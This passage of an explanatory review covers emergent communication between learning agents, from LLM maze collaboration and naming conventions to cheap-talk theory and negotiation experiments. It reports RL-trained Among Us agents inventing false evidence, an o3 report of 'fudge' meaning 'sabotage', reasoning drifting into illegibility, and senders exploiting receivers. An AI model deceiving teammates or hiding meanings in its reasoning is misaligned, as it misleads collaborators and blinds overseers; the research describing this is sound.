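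### Has emergent communication been shown to be the best tool for any task?

In 2024 the answer was no. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, concluded that research had not established any one task as "definitively helped by emergent communication". Researchers had compared emergent protocols with hand-written ones and with learned messages made of continuous numbers, but they mostly used these alternatives as reference points and had not tested the strongest versions of each against each other. A convincing demonstration would need to show an emergent protocol beating the best alternative on a particular task in realistic conditions.

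Later work has produced better results without making that comparison. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a single protocol for tasks with different numbers of agents, observations and actions. It beat methods without communication on several benchmarks, which is good evidence that learned messages can be useful in more than one setting. *SANEmerg* (2026) reports improvements of up to 28% over existing emergent methods with 46% less bandwidth, but beating other emergent methods doesn't show whether a different kind of approach would do better. The gains that Pina and colleagues found don't show this either, because their agents' messages are continuous numbers, which Boldt and Mortensen mostly treat as a rival to emergent language.

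In direct comparisons, engineered messages have generally done better than learned ones. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), agents dividing up tasks on a grid did far better with an engineered protocol than with a learned one. However, the learned sender had only one bit per step while the engineered one sent a list of numbers, so bandwidth alone might explain the difference. The robot experiments ruled out that explanation, and the scripted sender still won clearly with the robot arms and narrowly in the driving task, though the two senders tied in the humanoid experiments.

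The 2024 verdict therefore still seems right, although these comparisons favor hand-written codes because four fixed targets are easy to name in advance. Boldt and Mortensen expect emergent communication to win clearly only on tasks that are too open-ended or changeable for anyone to write a suitable code beforehand, and in which people also need to understand the messages.

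## Do the results carry over to agents built on language models?

Agents built on large language models, which are programs trained to predict text, start with a human language, unlike most of the agents in the experiments so far. This removes much of the joint exploration problem, because the receiver can make sense of the first message it gets. But the agents still have to pass on facts that only one of them has and settle conventions that English leaves open, such as whether the first number in a pair of coordinates is the row or the column.

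Most researchers study these agents by prompting the models and letting them talk, without changing their weights. A model can still adapt during a conversation because earlier messages stay in its input, but no reward changes how it communicates. These experiments show how models already tend to behave together. Testing the mechanism described in earlier sections, in which reward changes both sender and receiver, requires training the models together.

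### Half a map each

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, prompted 32 models to solve mazes of six by six cells, in which the route usually took seven to nine steps. Each of two agents got a copy of the maze with about half the cells hidden, and the two copies together showed everything. Both agents had to agree on each move, but they could write whatever they liked. Another model then extracted their route from the transcript. The score was

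(a − b)/a,

where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still to go from the last valid position. A pair that stops two steps short in an eight-step maze scores 0.75.

The experimenters also gave single agents either the complete map or both half-maps, to separate skill at mazes from skill at collaboration. About half the models were nearly perfect with the complete map, and about a third did significantly worse with two half-maps. Nearly all did worse working with a copy of themselves than working alone. This drop tended to be largest for distilled models, which developers train to imitate larger ones.

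One English conversation between two copies of Grok 3 failed because the first agent gave positions as row and column without saying so, while the second used column and row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in both systems, so agreeing on them didn't expose the mismatch.

The opening message often decided whether a pair avoided such trouble. OpenAI's o3 began by setting out a coordinate system and its part of the map, while the weaker GPT-4.1 mini explained only what the map symbols meant. Together they scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did, partly because o3 then imitated its partner's looser style. In another test, o3 wrote only the first message before a weaker model took over. That message substantially raised the score, even though o3 had seen only half the map and couldn't have given away the route. Across 53 pairings, a measure of how thoroughly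 the agents had established common ground correlated with their scores at 0.69. Stronger models are better at both, but an association remained after Davidson and colleagues controlled for model family and route length.

Communication may not explain the whole gap between working alone and working together, because a single agent could review its entire route before submitting it, whereas a pair was committed to each move as soon as both agreed. The gap also need not be permanent, since GPT-5, one of the strongest models in the study, lost very little when it worked with a copy of itself, even on ten-by-ten mazes.

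Practice doesn't necessarily help prompted models. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, a 2025 comparison of people and language models using a small artificial language, pairs of models coordinated in the first round but didn't improve after that, while pairs that included a person kept improving. The models also used fewer distinct labels than people (a unique-label ratio of 0.62, compared with 0.84).

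### Conventions without a central rule

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied agents that had no private information to pass on. In their naming game, two agents were drawn at random from a population of 24, and each picked one of ten letters. Under the rules in the prompt, each agent gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt included the agent's last five interactions, but no mention of a population and no instruction to seek general agreement.

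With three of the four models tested, the whole population used the same letter by about the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of 200 also reached agreement. As in the restaurant example, the agents only had to make the same choice, so the result is little evidence of how well they inform each other.

Populations settled on some letters far more often than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, populations always settled on A, which individual agents already preferred. A bias could also develop as agents interacted. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M picked M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction and 48.7% in their second, neither significantly different from half, but 56.3% in their third.

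The bias came from how the agents responded to their history. Agents that had played M and met Q, then switched to Q and met M, chose M next in 85% of cases. When the letters were swapped, agents chose Q next in only 45% of cases. M therefore became slightly more common, so agents that used it succeeded more often, and they nearly always kept a letter that had just succeeded. Testing a single agent without any history would not have revealed this bias. Such biases might lead separate populations of the same model to agree on a letter, but the favoured letters differed between models.

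Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter, to find out how many it took to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% of a population of 48, which is a single agent, to 67% of a population of 24. These two populations used different models, but they also differed in size and memory length, so the models alone may not account for the whole range. Within each model, the favoured letter was harder to displace. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured letter even when no such agents were added. A comparable experiment with people had found a threshold of 25%.

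All these agents could meet anyone in their population. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) let each agent meet only its neighbours in a network. They simulated up to 100,000 agents using tables of choice probabilities extracted from four models, and each population chose between two words. Agreement took up to twelve times as long in sparse networks, and occasionally a different word won. With GPT-4o, "she" beat "he" in at least 95% of runs when everyone could meet, but "he" won most runs when each agent had only four neighbours.

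The network mattered even more for committed minorities. In the most uneven network, the median share needed to overturn a convention was 3% if the committed agents had the most connections, 16% if their positions were random and 35% if they had the fewest. An estimate from a population where everyone meets can therefore overstate how hard a convention is to overturn.

Every population in these two studies consisted of copies of one model. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) raises the concern that a code between copies may depend on their shared weights, much as parameter sharing helped the agents in the switch riddle. Its experiment pairs two different models and revises only their prompts, based on whether the receiver picked the right object. This adds learning from reward without changing the weights.

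### Training a team on its own results

Joint training has produced much less direct evidence. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to the earlier experiments. Its agents played a version of the game Among Us, in which four crewmates carry out tasks while one impostor tries to kill them. When a crewmate finds a body, the players discuss it in ordinary text and vote to eject a suspect. The crewmates all receive a reward of 1 if they win or −1 if they lose, and also earn rewards for completing tasks.

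Nothing in that reward requires English. The experimenters therefore added a common safeguard, which replaces the reward r with

r − λ log [π(a | h) / π₀(a | h)].

π(a | h) is the probability that the trained model writes a particular token (a word or part of one) after history h, π₀ is the same probability in the original model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is 0.18 if training raises a token's probability from 50% to 60%, and 10.8 if training raises a nonsensical token's probability from 0.001% to 50%.

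When λ was too low, every model trained by reinforcement learning stopped writing natural language after a few iterations and began to write random tokens. Their performance also stopped improving, so this looks more like a breakdown than an efficient private code.

In some runs where all the crewmates learned at once, they developed a working convention in which silence meant "crewmate". Each wrote a blank line when its turn came, so only the impostor spoke, and the crewmates voted out whoever had spoken. This won nearly every game against the first impostor, but would fail against one that knew the rule, or if one crewmate didn't follow it. The experimenters prevented this convention by keeping one crewmate's weights fixed, so that this crewmate couldn't adapt to the others' new habits.

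The final version also trained listening and speaking directly, for the same purpose as the terms Eccles and colleagues used. To train listening, crewmates learned to predict the impostor from the discussion. To train speaking, a speaker received a reward equal to the increase in the total probability that living crewmates assigned to the true impostor, so raising three crewmates' probabilities from 0.3 to 0.5 each would give a reward of 0.6. The full method won about twice as often as reinforcement learning alone, and most of the gain came from training listening.

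The agents' messages stayed in English, and crewmates accused suspects and cited evidence. They also invented evidence when that was more convincing, even though their teammates shared their interest in finding the impostor. Sarkar and colleagues had rewarded them for moving others towards the right vote, and a false statement could do that as well as a true one. Messages from a jointly trained team can therefore be readable but inaccurate about what its members saw.

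### Do the messages get shorter?

The results carry over when training penalizes long messages. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) reports 20–35% fewer message turns and about 18–22% fewer tokens, with work of similar or better quality. *Agent-GSPO* (2025) also penalizes communication in the reward, and its agents learned to stay silent when they had little to add. On one benchmark they used 0.92 million tokens, compared with 1.5 million for a system in which models debate, and were slightly more accurate. On another they used 7.2 million tokens, compared with 22 million, and accuracy was almost six percentage points higher. Debate uses a lot of tokens, though, so part of the saving may come from the choice of comparison.

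Token counts alone don't show whether a team has stopped repeating itself or developed a private shorthand. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested this with human listeners. They trained a speaker model to describe one of four images to a listener model whose weights they kept fixed. For each image, the speaker produced four descriptions, and training favoured the shortest one that the listener model understood.

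The trained speaker then played with people. Over a game that repeated the same photographs several times, its messages became 41% shorter while the listeners' success rose by about 15%. With abstract shapes, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. When training rewarded only success, messages grew 7% longer over the game, and when it rewarded only brevity, listeners understood less. This matches what Chaabouni and colleagues found with invented codes. But only the speaker learned, so the experiment doesn't show how two learners would change the language they share.

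### Do the messages stay readable?

When they trained earlier, smaller language models on referential games in 2020, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman already saw the meanings of words shift. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, explain why reward permits such changes. They study single models that write out their reasoning z before giving an answer y to a question x. If the reward depends only on a correct answer, training maximises the probability

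π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) π(y | x, z).

The reasoning can change in any way, provided the second factor changes to match. The same argument extends to a team in which z is the sender's message and y is the receiver's action. If both agents learn, they can give words new meanings without losing reward. If the receiver's weights are fixed, the sender has to use messages that the receiver already responds to correctly. That would explain why a fixed partner helps keep messages in ordinary language, although a fixed network may also respond to strings that no person would understand.

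Sullivan and Koller measured the effect in three small models trained on school mathematics problems. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, in which a model learns to copy worked solutions. Other models then read part of the trained models' reasoning, without the question, and guessed the final answer. A negative number in the last two columns of the table means that the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised training.

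| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Legibility to outside models | Legibility to models from other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Llama and Gemma became harder to read, even for models that had started from the same weights and trained on the same problems. Separate runs had drifted in different directions, as also happens in cross-play between agents that invent their own codes. Qwen, which could already solve most of the problems, showed no such drift. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a task requires new behaviour. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one dataset and three models that differ in other ways too.

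They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. Their definition of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. A model therefore drifts from the human distribution when it becomes more certain of the right answer, even if its reasoning doesn't change, or when it writes a new and correct argument in plain English. For this reason, the theorem doesn't show how much readability, if any, a team would have to give up to earn more reward.

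Agents whose language drifts may also keep familiar words but change their meanings, which is harder to notice than random tokens. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) cites a report that o3 consistently used "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in its written reasoning. The paper proposes testing how agents apply each term to the same events, restricting them to terms they use alike, and repeating the test later in case meanings have changed. This reduced disagreement by 51% in fine-tuned language models and by 72–96% in simpler simulations.

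## What happens to communication when the agents' rewards differ?

When agents' rewards differ, a sender can lose by telling the receiver something useful. This could not happen in most of the experiments so far, because the agents shared a reward. A sender that wants the receiver to do a little more than the receiver would choose has a reason to exaggerate, and a receiver that knows this has a reason to discount what it hears. Long before anyone trained neural networks to communicate, economists worked out how much information the sender can still convey under these conditions.

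### How much a biased sender can reveal

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows a number θ and a receiver who has to choose an action a. In the version that later work mostly uses, θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the payoffs are

receiver: −(a − θ)², sender: −(a − θ − b)².

Messages are cheap talk. The receiver wants the action to equal θ, while the sender wants it to equal θ + b, so the sender bias b is the distance between the actions they prefer.

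Suppose that θ is the share of a budget that a project needs, and that only the project's head knows it. Her manager wants to grant exactly θ, but she wants 0.1 more. If he believed every request, a head whose project needs 0.3 would ask for 0.4 and get it. Every head would do the same, so he would learn to subtract 0.1, and they would then add 0.2. The exaggeration would stop growing only at the top of the scale, where many heads ask for 1 and he can't tell their projects apart.

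The head can still report truthfully if the report is vaguer. Suppose she says only "low" when θ is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The manager's best response is the average need in each case, 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A head whose project needs 0.2 would like 0.3, but she can get only 0.15 or 0.65. Because 0.15 is closer, she truthfully says "low". At exactly 0.3 she would like 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts, so the boundary has to be at 0.3.

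Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium has this form. The sender divides the range into intervals and reveals only which one contains θ. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and corrected them, but the theorem itself was right. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, part of a course at MIT, derives the relation between neighbouring intervals, which gives the maximum number:

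1. The receiver responds to each interval with its midpoint.
2. A sender at a boundary c wants c + b and must be indifferent between the actions on either side, so c + b lies halfway between the two midpoints.
3. If the lower interval has length L and the upper one has length U, the point halfway between their midpoints is c + (U − L)/4. So U − L = 4b, and each interval is 4b longer than the one below it.
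4. If the lowest interval has length ℓ, the lengths of N intervals add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1.
5. Since ℓ has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1.

| Bias b | 2bN(N − 1) for N = 2, 3, 4 | Most intervals possible | Their lengths | Receiver's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2, 0.6, 1.2 | 3 | 0.13, 0.33, 0.53 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.4, 1.2, 2.4 | 2 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.031 |
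| 0.25 | 1, 3, 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.083 |

A receiver with no information has an average squared error of 1/12, or 0.083. With a bias of 0.05, the best code removes 81% of that error, and with a bias of 0.1 it removes 63%. At 0.25, the lower of two intervals would have zero length, so only babbling is left. The intervals are shortest at the bottom because the sender always wants more, which makes her low requests the most believable.

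The sender's average loss is the receiver's error plus b², so before either knows θ, both prefer the code with the most intervals, even though their interests conflict. Babbling is always an equilibrium too, though, so the bound limits what a stable code can convey but doesn't imply that agents will find the best one.

The bound also applies only to a single sender reporting a single number. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants a sale whatever the goods are worth. If the seller knows both values and says only which good is better, the buyer can believe the claim, since the seller doesn't care which good sells. In that example the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A receiver with two informed senders may learn everything if it can respond to any disagreement with an action that both senders dislike.

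### Do learning agents reach the bound?

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two Q-learners play this game with six possible states (0 to 1 in steps of 0.2), six messages and eleven actions. Both agents explored less as training went on. The experiment included 1,000 runs at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5.

A grid of states changes the limits slightly. With steps of 0.2, full honesty is an equilibrium for any bias up to 0.1, because exaggerating by one step would overshoot what the sender wants. As the bias b grows, the last informative code to disappear is the one that separates state 0 from the other five, whose average is 0.6. A sender in state 0 prefers an action of 0 to one of 0.6 as long as b is no more than 0.3, so above 0.3 the only equilibrium is babbling. *A note on optimal cheap talk equilibria in a discrete state space* (Frug, 2016) shows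 that the receiver's best equilibrium on such a grid still consists of intervals, which gives the simulations a benchmark.

The learners mostly reached a Nash equilibrium. The exceptions occurred at a few levels of bias, and in those cases an agent could have gained at most about 0.00085 on average by changing its behaviour. Messages became less informative as the bias grew. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, pairs settled on either the best equilibrium or the second best.

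The learners did less well where full honesty was possible. They were fully honest only when the bias was almost zero, and by about 0.05 they were already using the code that is the best available just above 0.1. More exploration brought them closer to the best equilibrium. In the laboratory experiments that Condorelli and Furlan cite, people playing the game tend to reveal more than the best equilibrium allows, but these learners did not exceed that bound, which dates from 1982.

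### Negotiators and free messages

Neural networks in a more complex game seemed at first to do much worse. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent had a private value, from 0 to 10, for each kind of item. The agents took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's last proposal. Both earned nothing if they failed to agree within a turn limit, which was set at random between four and ten.

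The experimenters opened or closed two channels between the agents. Through the proposal channel, each agent saw the division that the other proposed, and through the free channel, each could send up to six arbitrary symbols. When the proposal channel was closed, agents still made proposals, but their partners had to accept or refuse them without seeing them. The table gives the total value the agents obtained, as a share of the most they could have obtained together.

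| Each agent's reward | No channel | Free messages | Free messages and visible proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of its own items | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| The value of both agents' items | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Free messages made no real difference for selfish agents, since scores varied widely around both averages. A score of 0.75 is poor, because agents could score almost as well by ignoring values when dividing the items. An item is worth 5 to a given agent on average, and 6.8 to whichever of the two values it more, so giving everything to one agent, for example, achieves about 5/6.8, or 0.73. This fits the behavior Cao and colleagues saw. Selfish agents with free messages took turns taking all the items, and most of their messages repeated one symbol.

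Agents that shared the joint reward did well even without communicating. If one agent takes every kind of item it values above 5 and leaves the rest, the pair scores about 0.93. Free messages nevertheless raised their score to nearly the maximum. Cao and colleagues trained a separate network to guess the agents' private values from the messages. It was right about the second agent's values 81% of the time (chance was 20%), but about the first agent's only 26% of the time. The second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener. For selfish pairs, the figures were 25% and 21%.

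Visible proposals helped selfish agents because they were binding. An accepted proposal determines what both agents receive, so an agent can't offer one division and impose another. With visible proposals, the agents also compromised. The first agent's final reward was 0.24 below the value of its opening proposal, and the second agent's was 0.18 below. Adding free messages to visible proposals made little difference, as the middle half of the scores ran from 0.81 to 0.95 with or without them.

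However, the paper's appendix reports that when the limit was always ten turns, selfish agents scored 0.23 without a channel and 0.74 with free messages. Cao and colleagues do not explain this gap. The low score without a channel suggests that silent pairs usually failed to reach a valid agreement, and messages may have helped them reach one. But 0.74 is again about what a division that ignores values would achieve, so it is not evidence that the agents told each other what they wanted.

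In another experiment, one agent trained with a community of ten, some selfish and some pursuing the joint reward. A selfish agent that moved first and could see proposals obtained 81% of its possible reward from the community's only cooperative member. When the agents carried name tags, it obtained 96%, evidently because knowing who was cooperative helped it exploit that agent.

Cao and colleagues concluded that agents need to cooperate for language to emerge. They cited Crawford and Sobel for the view that we should expect no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. This overstates the theorem. A finite difference in interests rules out full honesty when states are continuous, but a sender with a bias of 0.1 can still remove 63% of the receiver's error.

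### Varying the conflict by degrees

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) tests the claim that communication requires cooperation by varying the conflict between two agents in steps. The sender sees its own target, a random point on a circle, and sends one symbol. The receiver's target is b degrees further round, but the receiver sees neither target and must choose a point using only the symbol. Each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target. The agents' interests are identical at b = 0° and directly opposed at b = 180°, where the two losses always add up to 180°.

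If the messages carry no information, each agent's average loss is 90°. Any lower loss for either agent must come from the messages, since the agents have no other way to affect each other. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained small neural networks at seven levels of conflict. Each agent minimised only its own loss, and the sender learned by REINFORCE.

The agents' combined loss rose roughly in proportion to b. At moderate levels of conflict, they communicated effectively with an ordinary learning method and no bonus for communicating. By about 120°, they conveyed only negligible and erratic amounts of information. This broadly agrees with Crawford and Sobel, but nobody has worked out the equilibria of the circular game, so there is no exact bound to compare with. The results at each level came from the best of 100 combinations of training settings, so they are evidence that selfish agents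 can learn to communicate, but not that they usually will.

### Information that one agent would rather not give

A low combined loss doesn't guarantee that both agents benefit. The table shows three outcomes when the targets are 120° apart.

| Point the receiver chooses | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own target | 0° | 120° | 120° | 14,400 |
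| Halfway between the targets | 60° | 60° | 120° | 7,200 |
| Unrelated to the message | 90° on average | 90° on average | 180° | 16,200 |

The first two outcomes have the same sum, and in both the receiver uses information about the sender's target. But in the first, the sender would have been better off without the channel. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this manipulation, and reserve "communication" for cases where both agents gain. Their use of "manipulation" is broader than the everyday one. It includes the familiar case where a sender harms the receiver by deceiving it, but the agent that benefits may also be the receiver, which reads a cue that the sender would do better to hide. Measures of how much a message changes behaviour can't distinguish manipulation from useful communication, and influence rewards have the same problem.

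Manipulation appeared in training when the sender's message was a number instead of a symbol. The sender's network chose the mean and variance of a normal distribution and sampled its message from it. These codes had a lower combined loss than the ones made of symbols. But in the best runs at 120° and 150°, the receiver hit its own target almost exactly, while the sender usually lost close to the full b degrees, which was worse than with no communication.

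The sender could have avoided this exploitation by sending numbers unrelated to its target, which would have held its average loss to 90°. Its failure to do so suggests a problem with learning. Losses were shared much more evenly when the network produced the logarithm of the variance, which is easier to train than the variance itself, and this supports that explanation. The exploitation therefore came from a detail of the sender's design, and continuous messages don't always lead to it.

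Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest choosing training settings by the sum of squared losses, which favours an even split. The table shows why they treat this only as a rule of thumb. At 120°, the sum is lowest for the even split, but it is still lower for exploitation than for silence. Comparing each agent's loss with 90°, the loss in silence, is a better check, but it can also miss exploitation. At b = 60°, a receiver that always hits its own target leaves the sender with a loss of only 60°, so both agents do better than in silence even though the sender bears the entire loss.

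### An agent that hid its offers

The requirement that both agents gain suggests a different explanation for the failed negotiations. Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt the negotiation game and got similar results when proposals were visible. Without a channel, the first agent took nearly everything, whereas the second had done so in the original experiments. Adding free messages did not change this. In the original experiments, free messages had led to a fairly even split on average, with the advantage swinging from one agent to the other. Noukhovitch and colleagues could not reproduce that split, even with help from the original experimenters.

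To find out whether the agents were unable to communicate or had learned not to, the researchers replaced the free symbols with a choice to reveal or hide the current proposal for each of the three kinds of item. The agents could then reveal everything without needing a code. The second agent revealed much of its proposals, while the first learned to hide everything.

The first agent benefited from hiding, because it took almost all the items in silence but only about half when proposals were visible. On this account, a channel between selfish agents may go unused because the agent that profits from silence has learned successfully. Cao and colleagues had suggested that the channel failed because the agents played single games and so could not punish a liar later. That may still be true in other games, but the masking experiment shows that lying was not the main obstacle in this one.

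Noukhovitch and colleagues then changed how the game ends. An agent could no longer accept a proposal without seeing it, and the game ended only when one agent repeated the division the other had just proposed. Both agents now did badly without messages. Both did better with free messages, but learning was somewhat unstable and their combined total was still low.

This is good evidence that selfish agents can learn to use a free channel when both stand to gain. It is weaker evidence about negotiation, because the new rule also required the agents to coordinate by naming the same division. A message could help with that even if it revealed nothing about their values.

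### A code that never settles

Condorelli and Furlan's learners stayed close to what static theory allows. Calvano and colleagues studied nearly the same game in 2026 and found that a learning sender can exceed that limit. In their version, only the sender learns by trial and error. The receiver knows the sender's current code, including how often it experiments, and always responds with the best action. Calvano and colleagues have in mind a platform such as Airbnb that suggests prices to many hosts, none of whom can influence how its algorithm learns.

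When interests agree, this sender achieves at least 98% of the possible gain in the baseline, a grid of 21 states. The possible gain is the elimination of all the error the receiver would make without information. The guarantee holds because in a stable code, states that share a message must be next to each other, the middle state must have its own message, and neighbouring groups can differ in size by at most one. With 21 states, the coarsest such code gives the middle state and its two neighbours separate messages, followed on each side by groups of two, three and four. With a distance of 1 between states, the squared errors within these groups add up to 15, compared with 770 without information, so at most 1.9% of the possible gain is lost.

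In 1,000 simulations that started from babbling, the sender obtained between 98.0% and 99.5% of the possible gain. It did not end up fully honest, even when it started that way. Because the sender sometimes sends a random message, the receiver trusts each message a little less and moves its action towards the middle. When the state is low, the sender then does better by claiming an even lower one, and states near the two ends start to share messages. When the sender reduced its experimentation very slowly, it nearly always became fully honest.

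With a bias, no code is stable. Calvano and colleagues prove that the sender never settles on any equilibrium of the game once b exceeds half the distance between states, which is 0.025 on their grid. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, its code kept moving:

1. In the highest states, the sender uses one or a few shared messages, and this part of the code stays fixed.
2. In a lower state, the sender wants a higher action than it is getting, so it learns to use the message of a state above.
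3. The receiver knows this at once and lowers its response to that message. The sender in the higher state now gets too low an action and moves to a message higher still.
4. The lowest message falls out of use, except by accident. Since it now carries no information, the receiver responds to it with an action near 0.5.
5. The sender starts to use that message in states near the middle, and the rotation continues.

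Below the fixed part, almost every state has its own message at any moment. The receiver knows the current code, so it can infer the state almost exactly despite the exaggeration. In these simulations, both agents earned more on average than in the best static equilibrium. With a continuous range of states, that equilibrium would divide the range into only two intervals at either bias. At a bias of 0.2, their lengths would be 0.1 and 0.9, which would remove just 27% of the receiver's error.

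### Is the bound a hard limit?

The 1982 result limits how much a code can convey when neither agent has a reason to change it. The simulations don't contradict the theorem, because the cycling sender always has a reason to change its code and keeps doing so. They do show that a learned protocol can convey more than the bound allows. A sender that adapts gradually can stay out of equilibrium indefinitely, and both agents can be better off as a result.

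This depends heavily on how quickly the receiver adjusts. Each exaggeration would mislead a receiver that still interpreted messages the old way, but this one adjusts before the sender can benefit for long. Calvano and colleagues extend their results to receivers that learn faster than the sender. They conjecture that a receiver that lags behind would get less information, and that the code might even collapse into babbling. In most emergent communication experiments, the two agents learn at similar speeds, and neither knows the other's current policy.

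Condorelli and Furlan's experiment is closer to that situation, and its learners stayed within the bound. But one study also used six states and let experimentation fade to nothing, while the other used 21 states and kept a small amount of experimentation permanently. Neither study varied the receiver's speed alone, so that speed is a plausible but unproven explanation for the different results.

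In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, reducing experimentation more slowly helped the sender become fully honest when the agents' interests agreed, but eventually made the sender worse off when they didn't. A designer who doesn't know whether interests agree therefore can't choose a single schedule that is best in both cases.

The shifting code also makes it harder to infer shared interests from informative messages. If agents always settled into an equilibrium, a receiver's ability to estimate θ to within a few hundredths would be good evidence of a small bias. But at a bias of 0.2, a receiver that keeps up with a moving code may estimate θ far more accurately than the static bound allows, while the sender keeps adjusting its messages to push the receiver's action upwards.

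## Does a shared protocol give agents shared goals?

In most experiments so far, the agents shared a reward before they had a protocol, and that reward made informative messages worth sending. Shared interests therefore help to produce a protocol. We can test whether a protocol also produces shared interests by letting two agents learn a protocol and then changing the reward for one of them.

Suppose a pair in the two-state game has learned that symbol 1 stands for A and symbol 2 for B, so both earn 1 every time. Then the sender's reward changes so that it earns 1 whenever the receiver acts for A, whatever the state is, while the receiver still earns 1 for matching the state. If the sender keeps to the code, it now earns only 0.5 on average. If it always sends symbol 1, it earns 1, and the receiver's average falls from 1 to 0.5. The sender can do this only because the receiver learned to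 act for A on seeing symbol 1 while their rewards agreed, and a receiver that had never learned the code would not be affected.

The receiver can stop relying on the symbol, but this does not restore its reward to the earlier level. No other informative code is stable either, because in both states the sender would use whichever symbol made the receiver more likely to act for A. Relearning helps the receiver more when A is less common. The table compares the original game with one where A occurs 30% of the time.

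| | Sender, A 50% | Receiver, A 50% | Sender, A 30% | Receiver, A 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender keeps to the code | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Sender always sends 1, and the receiver trusts it | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Receiver has learned to ignore the symbols | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |

An established protocol can give agents a reason to cooperate when they meet repeatedly, because the sender loses future rewards if the receiver stops listening. In the 30% game, the sender earns 0.3 per round by being honest and nothing once the receiver stops listening. Suppose the sender discounts future rewards by 1% per round and the receiver never trusts it again after detecting the lying. Constant honesty is then worth more than constant lying if the receiver would catch on within 35 rounds. But the sender's goal is still to get A in every state, and it would lie if it expected to get away with it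 for longer.

### Talking about which goal to pursue

Communication can also help agents choose a common goal when each could pursue several. Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues (2022), in *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments*, studied agents that choose their own goals during training. Two agents move around a room with six landmarks. Six of the goals are each met when one particular landmark is reached. The other 15 are each met when a particular pair is reached, which takes both agents. Each agent is rewarded only for its own goal, and the reward is twice as large if the goal needs both agents.

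If both agents choose at random from the 21 goals, they choose the same two-landmark goal only about 3% of the time. Nisioti and colleagues therefore added a short exchange before each episode, which they call the Goal-coordination game:

1. One agent, picked at random, becomes the leader and chooses a goal at random.
2. The leader sends one of 30 messages, favouring those that have earned it the most with that goal.
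3. The follower chooses its own goal, favouring those that have earned it the most after that message.
4. Both agents act. Each then updates its estimate of how much its own goal earns when paired with that message.

Each agent uses the same table of these estimates as leader and as follower, so a pair is unlikely to end up with opposite codes in the two directions, as the agents did in *Successful Misunderstandings*.

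Nisioti and colleagues then tested the agents by giving both agents in each pair the same goal. Pairs that had chosen their goals independently in training averaged a reward of 0.828, while pairs that had used the Goal-coordination game averaged 0.914, almost as high as the 0.917 for pairs whose goals a central program had always matched. Telling independent agents each other's goals did not help much, apparently because most of their goals were incompatible. In the Goal-coordination game, the message helped by changing which goal the follower chose.

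This is evidence that a learned protocol can align what agents are trying to do at a given moment. It does not show that the protocol gave them a common interest, because each agent could already earn a reward for any of the 21 goals, and the two-landmark goals gave a larger reward only if the partner helped. The message let them choose the same goal.

The follower also departed from the leader's goal when another goal offered a higher reward. In a run where two-landmark goals earned four times the reward of single-landmark ones, one leader's message meant that the leader was going to the sixth landmark. The follower then adopted the goal of having both the second and sixth landmarks reached, so it went to the second and relied on the leader to reach the sixth. Nisioti and colleagues call this the "risky follower". Both agents used the message successfully, but they had different goals.

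### What mediators and binding commitments add

When interests conflict, a signal can make a group better off without changing what anyone wants. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each either swerves or goes straight. The table gives one driver's payoff, and the game is the same for the other.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
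|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 6 | 2 |
| Go straight | 7 | 0 |

The drivers would earn 12 in total if both swerved, but this is not an equilibrium, because either could earn more by going straight. In two equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, for a total of 9. In a third, each swerves with probability 2/3, and the total averages 9.33.

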